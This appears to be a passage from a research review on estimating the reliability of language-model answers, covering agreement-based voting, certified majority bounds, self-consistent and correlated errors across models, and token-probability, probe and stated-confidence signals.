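The test of Sim-Any measured the similarity of every pair of answers to a question, usually as the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It then used a t-test to check whether the similarities of right answers had a higher average than those of wrong answers. One question seldom provides enough data, so the test also pooled questions into random groups and calculated the share of groups that passed.

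The experiments covered eight datasets in question answering, summarization and text-to-SQL, the task of turning a request in plain language into a database query. Models such as Granite 13B and Llama 2 70B, now several generations old, gave 30 answers to each question. All three versions of the hypothesis held on average on every dataset, but support was weaker for small groups of questions. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions, groups had to contain five or six questions each before 60% of the groups passed the test for Sim-Any. A confidence score has to work on single questions, so these results support the hypothesis only moderately.

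Some features of the design probably make the evidence for the hypothesis look stronger than it is. For question answering, Xiao and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference, and they also measured similarity by shared words, so wording could affect both measures, much as answer length did in the experiments by Santilli and colleagues. The text-to-SQL results are more convincing on this point because Xiao and colleagues ran each query on the database and checked what it returned. The t-test also treats pairs as independent even though each answer appears in many pairs. Finally, the 30 answers came from six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5, and Xiao and colleagues found that mixing temperatures strengthened the result, perhaps because high temperatures produce answers that are both unusual and wrong.

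The hypothesis held less well for a model that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one of the text-to-SQL datasets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied. Their comparison can't settle this because the two models also came from different families, Code Llama and DeepSeek. If they are right, fine-tuning would weaken the signal these methods use, which matters for deployment because companies often fine-tune models for a particular job.

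Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, found related support in a set of 500 math problems. The model's most common answer had a smaller and more variable lead over other answers on problems that humans had labeled as harder, even though the model had no access to those labels. The labels measure difficulty rather than error, though, and a model can repeat a wrong answer to an easy problem.

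The evidence supports the consistency hypothesis as a tendency across many questions. There are exceptions, including self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all samples.

### Sample size and cost

An answer's agreement rate across a few samples is only an estimate of how often the model would give that answer if asked indefinitely. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.18 with 5 samples and 0.06 with 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

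With five samples, the agreement rate is too coarse to distinguish questions whose true agreement rates differ considerably. A question with a true rate of 0.8 will produce five matching answers about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.95 will do so about three quarters of the time.

Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. If three answers are equally likely, the true agreement rate is 0.33, but at least two of any five samples must match, so the measured rate cannot fall below 0.4. Small samples bias entropy downward, because five samples can show at most five groups even if the model would produce more with further sampling. Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples on the smallest model they tested.

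The temperature setting also affects the agreement rate. At a lower temperature, a model repeats its most probable answer more often, so it appears more certain even though the model itself has not changed. An outsider who can neither set nor find out the temperature therefore cannot assume that agreement rates for two providers' models are on the same scale.

Average similarity, like the agreement rate, is not the probability that an answer is right. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' TriviaQA run, the average similarity of five separately sampled answers was 38%, while accuracy was 51%. The AUROC was still 0.79, so the scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

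Five samples cost about five times as much as one, and methods that also run an NLI model on every pair of answers cost more. Varying the number of samples per question can save money. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that voting error across a dataset falls as a power law in the number of samples, and that a fixed budget reduces error more when difficult questions get more of the samples. *CGES* stops sampling once one answer has enough support, but it weights the answers with token probabilities or a separate scoring model, so it needs more than the text of the answers.

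### What a vote can certify

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan ask how many samples a tester needs before trusting that the vote has found the model's most common answer, the one it would give most often over an unlimited number of samples. Statisticians call this the mode. Let δ be the gap between the mode's probability and that of its nearest rival. Compare the mode with one rival at a time. Each sample changes the mode's lead by +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so after n samples the expected lead is at least nδ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its average, puts the chance that the lead has vanished at no more than e^(−nδ²/2). With k possible answers there are k − 1 rivals, so

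P(vote ≠ mode) ≤ (k − 1) e^(−nδ²/2)

Solving for n gives the number of samples that keeps the chance of error below ε:

n ≥ (2/δ²) ln((k − 1)/ε)

If the true probabilities in the Olympics example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then δ is 0.3, and a 5% error limit requires 82 samples. This bound is cautious, as Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's normal approximation suggests that about 25 would be enough. If one answer has probability 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the bound falls to 36, because the second most likely answer is further behind the first. If there are three answers and the top two are only 0.05 apart, the bound rises to nearly 3,000.

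The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that one answer is strictly the most likely. The samples are not independent if the tester asks for five answers in one reply, because each later answer then depends on the earlier ones. The formula also requires δ, which the tester does not know in advance.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that tests after each new sample whether the most common answer so far is really ahead. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the next answer will match the current leader. If the leader is not really ahead, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. A tester can therefore check the total after every sample and stop once it reaches 1/ε, without the repeated checks weakening the guarantee. In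 its simplest form, the rule runs one such bet against the runner-up and another against all remaining answers combined.

The second bet is a problem when the remaining answers are many and rare. Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.3, the runner-up 0.1, and 60 other answers 0.01 each. The leader is the mode, but the 60 rare answers add up to 0.6, so the simplest form of the rule will probably never certify it. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares the chosen answer with each rival separately and puts a limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. That limit matters in small samples, because an answer with a probability of 0.26 will be missing from ten samples about 5% of the time. The rule requires the tester to name the answer to be certified before sampling starts.

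The formulas for these guarantees contain only the probabilities of the model's own answers, so none of the guarantees show that an answer is true. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples make the vote "correct" with high probability, but in their proof "correct" means that the vote matches the mode. Ota and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee is distinct from correctness.

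If the first two probabilities in the Olympics example were swapped, the model would answer Berlin 60% of the time and Garmisch-Partenkirchen 30% of the time. The bound would still require 82 samples, and the certificate would be just as strong, but it would certify Berlin, the wrong answer. A single sample would be right 30% of the time, while a vote over 25 samples would be right only about 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise notes that extra samples make a wrong mode more stable. It adds that when the mode is right on most questions in a test set, larger votes can look uniformly better, hiding the questions where they reduce accuracy.

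This limits the use Ota and colleagues have in mind. Their example is an emergency department where a model's urgency score determines how soon a doctor sees a patient. Their rule could keep the chance of misidentifying the model's usual score below, say, 1%, but the patient's risk depends on whether that score is right, which only graded cases can establish.

Training can also raise agreement without checking whether the answers are correct. In test-time reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that this shifts probability towards the mode, the model's most likely answer. For example, if training multiplies the weight of the mode by four, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.86, 0.11 and 0.04, and the number of samples the bound requires falls from 82 to 14. These figures are the same whether or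 not the most likely answer is correct.

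## When does agreement fail to show that an answer is right?

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times. If the five errors split 2, 2 and 1 among three wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote with three. If all five errors give the same wrong answer, that answer wins with five. The model is right equally often in both cases, but the agreement rate is 3/8 when the vote is right and 5/8 when it is wrong. A user who trusts higher agreement will trust the wrong result more.

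Voting therefore depends on how often errors coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the model gave wrong answer a. For the 2, 2, 1 split, the index is (2 + 2 + 0) / 20 = 0.2. For five identical wrong answers, it is 20/20 = 1. For a split of 4 and 1, it is 0.6, and the four identical wrong answers outnumber the three right ones. Calculating the index requires ground truth, so a user with eight ungraded answers can calculate only the agreement rate.

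### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, where a model's answer is wrong and every further sample has the same meaning. They call these self-consistent errors, and all other wrong answers inconsistent errors. To find self-consistent errors, they took each model's answer at temperature zero, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and used an NLI model to check that all 16 entailed one another.

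Nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were tested on questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling can therefore expose a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small one's. The models date from 2024, and the counts depend on the sampling temperature, since some errors that never varied at a temperature of 0.5 would probably vary at 1.

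Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell the two kinds of error from right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.46 when they were self-consistent errors. Across four models and both question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. For each model and question set, the number of right answers was the same in both tests, and so was the number of wrong answers.

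The fall in semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all 15 samples have the same meaning, the ten used to calculate the entropy nearly always do too, so the entropy is about zero and no right answer can score lower. The AUROC drops below 0.5 because some right answers vary in meaning and so have higher entropy.

Results for methods that don't measure agreement are more informative. When Tan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The AUROC of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. These errors seem harder to detect even from inside the model. Combining the probe with one trained on a different model's internal states as it read the same answer brought the AUROC back up to 0.87, but an outside user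 of closed models cannot do this.

Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but they did not establish why these errors occur.

### How often high agreement is wrong

Self-consistent errors would matter little if they were rare among a model's repeated answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common they are using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants used three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model family from 2025, and drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. The others came from AIME, a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number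 from 0 to 999.

Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right for twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. This correlation is 1 if two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The difference may arise because errors can scatter over a thousand numbers on AIME but over only three wrong options on GPQA.

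The table shows the GPQA results for runs with an agreement rate of at least 0.8 and for the rest. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Model | Runs with agreement of at least 0.8 | Majority wrong, all runs | Majority wrong, agreement of at least 0.8 | Majority wrong, lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 48% | 36% | 68% |
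| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% | 62% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% | 65% |

When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, only slightly better than the model's overall error rate of 52%. The largest model's answers matched most often but were no more accurate than mini's, so high agreement gave little information about which of its answers to trust. Ding notes that training on human preferences can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test whether this happened here.

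Many of these errors recurred in separate runs. For 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

Some agreement may reflect an option's position rather than its content. Ding re-asked 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, with the options in two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there. A model that avoids D can show high agreement on a letter for reasons unrelated to the question.

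Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle. Avoiding D doesn't easily explain the fall, because the right answers had been spread evenly over the four letters from the start. With 48 questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so part of the fall may be chance.

The data have other weaknesses. The participants did not record which model versions they used, and they may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with known versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples per question. Average agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1 than for mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right on 48% of questions. The differences in calibration and correlation were in the same direction as before but were not statistically significant. The benchmark may also account for some errors, since a minority of GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to list a wrong answer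 as correct.

Ding also ran a small check on newer models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement rate of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions. Of the majority answers to those questions, 36% were wrong, compared with 42% of its answers overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 37% overall. High agreement was a useful sign of correctness for Sonnet but a weak one for Opus. Ding could not control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning, so the figures are not comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

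### What reasoning does to errors

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in size and training data too, so comparing the two cannot show what reasoning does to errors. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family that lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The experiment tested versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME, two other sets of math problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

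Reasoning raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model, the index rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

One possible explanation is that reasoning changes which questions a model gets wrong. The index can only be computed for questions with at least two wrong answers. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 117 such questions without reasoning but only 25 with it, and those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons on only the questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12. The individual comparisons are imprecise (four of the original ten have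 uncertainty ranges that include zero) and cover only two models, but the index rose consistently enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for these models.

Voting should then help reasoning models less, but on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors both for four reasoning models and for four others. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct.

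Reasoning makes errors more likely to coincide, but this did not make voting worse overall. Coinciding errors can decide the vote only when the right answer lacks a majority, and reasoning leaves fewer such questions. On average, fewer than half of the samples were right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. On questions where a minority of samples were right, the vote still found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This is consistent with coinciding errors making voting less accurate, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.10).

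Giving more weight to samples with higher confidence scores did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighted voting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, 5 of the 280 passed the usual 5% threshold, while chance alone would produce about 14. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, the tests could easily miss a small benefit. Althoubi did not test methods that discard doubtful samples before the vote.

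### Votes that make answers worse

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some questions. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model gives the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. On a third question, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time on average. A vote over 64 samples almost always fails on the first two questions and nearly always succeeds on the third, so average accuracy rises to about 32% even though accuracy falls on two of the three questions.

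Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. The study tested two small models that do not reason at length on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. That chance fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 70 on a few others. Bahuguna fixed the main predictions before analyzing 151 of the 198 questions, and they held on those 151. Llama's results are weaker evidence because its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

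Agreement did not reliably identify the questions that voting harms, so a system could not use it to decide when to avoid voting. For Qwen, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of questions when at least three quarters of the samples matched, 27.7% when between half and three quarters matched, and 33.9% when fewer did. For Llama, the figures were 28.6%, 33.3% and 30.4%, so its strongest agreement went with its lowest accuracy. Bahuguna also tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least six matched, and otherwise took a vote over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64 samples.

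Bahuguna found no mechanism that explains why agreement failed. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models were not reasoning models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed preference. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing wrong option B on a question, independent samples will mostly agree on B. To measure this effect, they estimated the model's preferences for each question from some runs and simulated independent samples with those preferences. They compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in another run where the majority was wrong.

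In Ding's data on the GPT-4.1 family, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open Qwen and Gemma models, which Zhang and colleagues sampled themselves, preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The GPT-4.1 answers came from many people using their own prompts, while the open models all received one fixed prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether the model family or the procedure caused the difference. When they allowed preferences to vary between runs, the simulation more than made up the shortfall on AIME, which is consistent with the prompts explaining the difference.

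When a fixed preference explains the agreement, the samples behave like independent draws, which is what the statistical guarantees for voting assume. Those guarantees therefore hold even though the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' method does not show where the preference comes from.

The models in Bahuguna's experiment were small and old, but much stronger models also give consistent wrong answers. Bahuguna cites work by a different Zhang and colleagues, who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions with the same meaning. The models got about nine in ten right, and 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the versions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which tests the same two models on altered questions, also treats consistent errors as something agreement cannot detect.

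High accuracy limits how misleading consistency can be, though. If one answer in ten is wrong and 60% of the errors are highly consistent, then consistent errors make up 6% of all answers. If nearly all the right answers were also consistent, a consistent answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, far less often than gpt-4.1's 48% on GPQA. Agreement can therefore be fairly safe to rely on for questions a model usually gets right but nearly worthless for questions that are hard for it, and agreement alone does not show which kind a user has asked.

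### Agreement between different models

Asking several models can help because different developers' models might make different mistakes, but how much it helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, only about 2% of their matching answers are wrong. If both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong option in 80% of those cases, the figure rises to about 12%. That is still below one model's 20% error rate, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be with independent errors.

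*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of benchmark results, 71 on another and 20 in a task with résumés. When two models both erred, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Zhang and colleagues summarize the paper's result as models agreeing 60% of the time when both err. Two models that picked wrong options at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

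Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of such questions, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. A second vendor's model may therefore give a customer little independent evidence that an answer is right. An earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), had found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the errors were random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer, but the actual share was usually higher and sometimes reached 100%.

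Ding found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share errors on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap in errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying the best one requires graded answers. Weak models can also pull a vote's accuracy below the best model's even when errors are independent.

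The benchmark paper also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That doesn't follow, because if each question had four options and 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, and a stronger model gets 84 of those questions right and repeats the first model's answer on 10 of the other 16. The stronger model repeats 10% of the first model's errors, but the two agree in 62.5% of the cases where both are wrong. A second model can therefore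 catch many errors by disagreeing, even if agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Disagreement between right answers

Low agreement can also mislead. Suppose a user asks for a country that borders Austria, and ten samples give Germany four times, Italy three times, Hungary twice and Switzerland once. All ten answers are right, yet the agreement rate is 0.4 and the semantic entropy is 1.28. By both measures, this question looks more doubtful than the Olympics question, which had an agreement rate of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.90 even though four of its ten answers were wrong.

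A model's answers can also differ because the question is ambiguous. If asked when a company was founded, a model may sometimes give the year the founders began work and sometimes the year they registered the company. Each date is right under one reading, so the system should ask the user which one they mean rather than draw more samples.

Whether answers count as agreeing also depends on the measure. Semantic entropy puts Germany and Italy in separate groups because neither answer entails the other. A method that looks for contradictions could handle the Austrian question better, since "Germany borders Austria" and "Italy borders Austria" can both be true. Two different birth dates for one person would still count as a contradiction. This method would not help with the founding date unless the answers state which event they mean.

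The audits by Ding, Bahuguna and Althoubi cannot show how common harmless disagreement is, because their benchmarks list one right answer per question and any other answer counts as an error. People who ask a deployed model for advice, a summary or a draft letter will often get several different but acceptable replies, so a low agreement rate is much weaker evidence of error for these requests than for a GPQA question.

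Varied answers can be a problem even when all of them are acceptable. If an airline's rules allow either a refund or a voucher, an agent can follow them while offering a refund to one customer and a voucher to another in the same situation. The airline may still want both customers to get the same offer. Repeat consistency then matters even if it isn't evidence of correctness.

### Ranking answers and saving samples

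Agreement is still useful despite these failures. It correlated positively with correctness in all twelve of Ding's combinations, including those with gpt-4.1, and none of the uncertainty ranges included zero. For every model in the GPQA table, low-agreement answers were wrong more often than high-agreement answers. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement, which is better than chance but well short of a guarantee.

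Agreement also compares fairly well with other signals. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, Ding found a rank correlation of 0.31 for the agreement rate, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. The sample was too small to establish that order, and the stated confidence was readable on only 39 questions. Althoubi's larger experiment gives clearer support. Agreement was the strongest single signal there, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models. Combining it with five other signals brought no average gain on benchmarks other than the one used to fit the combination.

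Multiple-choice tests can make any confidence signal look worse than it is, because a model sometimes guesses correctly. Althoubi estimates the effect by assuming that a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then a = K + (1 − K)c, so

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B, another open model, had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where c is 0.25. K is therefore 0.18, and about 53% of the model's right answers were lucky guesses. At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one but cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.47 + 0.53 / 2 = 0.735. The agreement rate's AUROC was 0.605, which is poor but closer to this limit than to the usual maximum of 1. Weak results on GPQA, including Ding's, may partly reflect this limit.

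Agreement can also reduce the number of samples that voting needs. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna's rule of accepting an answer when six of eight samples matched used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. Accepting a wrong majority early rarely adds an error, because the full vote would usually have returned the same wrong answer.

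Using agreement to decide which model should answer worked less well. Ding simulated a system that started with a cheap model and passed questions with low agreement to a more expensive one. It reached accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 34% when it passed on questions at random. Sending every question to gpt-4.1-mini would have given 40%. The system picked out harder questions, but it passed them to gpt-4.1, whose repeated answers agreed more often than mini's but were no more likely to be right.

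## Do the model's own probabilities or stated confidence work better than agreement?

When a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, its agreement rate is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Other signals can still differ between the two cases, including the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, information in its internal states that never reaches the text, and the confidence it states when prompted. How these signals compare with agreement depends largely on the question format and the model.

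### Probabilities and internal states

Sequence likelihood, the product of an answer's token probabilities, takes the least extra computation of any signal because the model computes those probabilities anyway. Hobelsberger and colleagues use its negative logarithm, so a higher value means less confidence. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.36 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.02. This measure penalizes long answers, and it scores an answer's wording rather than its claim. If a model could equally well write "Garmisch-Partenkirchen" or "the Bavarian town of Garmisch-Partenkirchen", each version gets only part of the probability that the model gives to the town.

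Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the possible tokens at one step. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, with tokens in place of groups of answers. On a ten-option question, a tester can compute it over the ten option letters, so it again ranges from 0 to 2.30 nats.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied a different probability, called P(True). The tester shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". This avoids the problem of competing wordings, because the verdict is a single token however long the answer is.

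A probe requires both graded answers and access to the model's internal states. The tester records the activations at one layer of the network as the model finishes each answer, then trains a small classifier to predict from those activations whether the answer was right. Once trained, the classifier takes almost no compute to run. However, it may have learned which subjects in the training questions the model is bad at, which may not help with other kinds of questions.

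| Signal | Access | Extra work per answer | Graded answers needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, token entropy | Token probabilities | None | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query | No |
| Probe | Internal states | Almost none | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few more tokens, or one short query | No |
| Agreement | Text | Several more answers and comparisons between them | No |
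| Stated confidence combined with samples | Text | Several more answers, often with extra queries | No |

Deeper access to the model helped detect the errors that agreement misses. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) and especially the probe distinguished self-consistent errors from right answers better than semantic entropy did. But many customers of closed reasoning models can't use the methods in the first three rows of the table.

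### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early result on calibration in large chat models. The pre-trained base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, made its calibration clearly worse.

A likely reason is that pre-training and post-training reward different things. Pre-training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best when its probabilities match the true ones. Reinforcement learning in post-training rewards whole answers. If answer A earns the reward 70% of the time and answer B earns it 30% of the time, the model gets the most reward by always giving A, so training pushes A's probability from 0.7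 towards 1.

Newer models can instead be underconfident. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and read the probabilities of the ten option letters. The model got 60.7% right. The entropy of these probabilities averaged 0.845 nats when the model was right and 1.567 when it was wrong. The probability of its top option averaged 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong, or about 0.43 over all questions. This is well below the model's accuracy, so the model was underconfident on average, and its ECE must be at least 0.17.

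The entropy gap is large, but two averages don't show how much right and wrong answers overlap. Sun's experiment gives some idea of the overlap, because it flagged every answer with entropy above 0.8 or a top probability below 0.6. That rule flagged 7,347 answers, but only 4,726 answers were wrong in total, so at least 2,621 of the flagged answers were right.

The model then got each flagged question again, along with its first answer and an instruction to discard that answer and start afresh. Accuracy rose to 84.0%. Asking every question a second time raised it to 84.4%, so re-asking the 4,685 unflagged questions added only about 38 correct answers. Either the model had already answered nearly all of those correctly, or it mostly repeated its mistakes, and the totals can't show which. The exact thresholds had little effect on final accuracy, which stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across 16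 settings, while the share of questions asked again ranged from 53% to 76%.

A jump of 23 points also suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 performed well below its ability with the first prompt. The probability of a letter depends on all the text before it, so the entropy might be quite different after the model has reasoned carefully. These figures are good evidence that entropy carries information about errors, but they come from one model with one prompt.

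### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence in its written answer, where any customer can read it. Stephanie Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic questions in 2022. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, which fits the finding that post-training had made GPT-4's calibration worse. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' stated confidence was too high.

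Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking a model for its confidence. In the simplest, the model reasons, answers and gives its confidence as a number. The second asks for the two best answers, with a confidence for each. The third, called VPD, asks for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. The fourth lets the model use phrases such as "fairly sure", which are converted to numbers using a fixed list.

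Across four models and three sets of open questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA), a single reply gave an average AUROC of 0.722 for the plain number, 0.746 for two answers, 0.771 for VPD and 0.698 for phrases. The best of the eleven sampling measures, SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.783 with five samples. A single VPD reply therefore did almost as well as five samples and an NLI model. VPD probably helps because a model that has to divide 100% among rival answers can't give 95% to each.

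The averages hide a difference between models. Each figure below is the mean AUROC over the three question sets.

| Model | Plain number, one reply | VPD, one reply | SelfCheckGPT, five samples | VPD, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.809 |

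Agreement works better than a single statement of confidence for the first three models but worse for GPT-5-mini. For GPT-5-mini, the best sampling measure, which also rewords the question, reached only 0.769. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model varies its wording more while keeping the same meaning, which would weaken measures based on similarity.

GPT-5-mini's result on CoQA is less reliable than its result on HotpotQA. Each test used 500 questions, and the model got about 95% of CoQA right, so its AUROC there depends on fewer than 30 wrong answers, compared with about 190 on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, its plain stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.831, and none of the eleven sampling measures exceeded 0.807.

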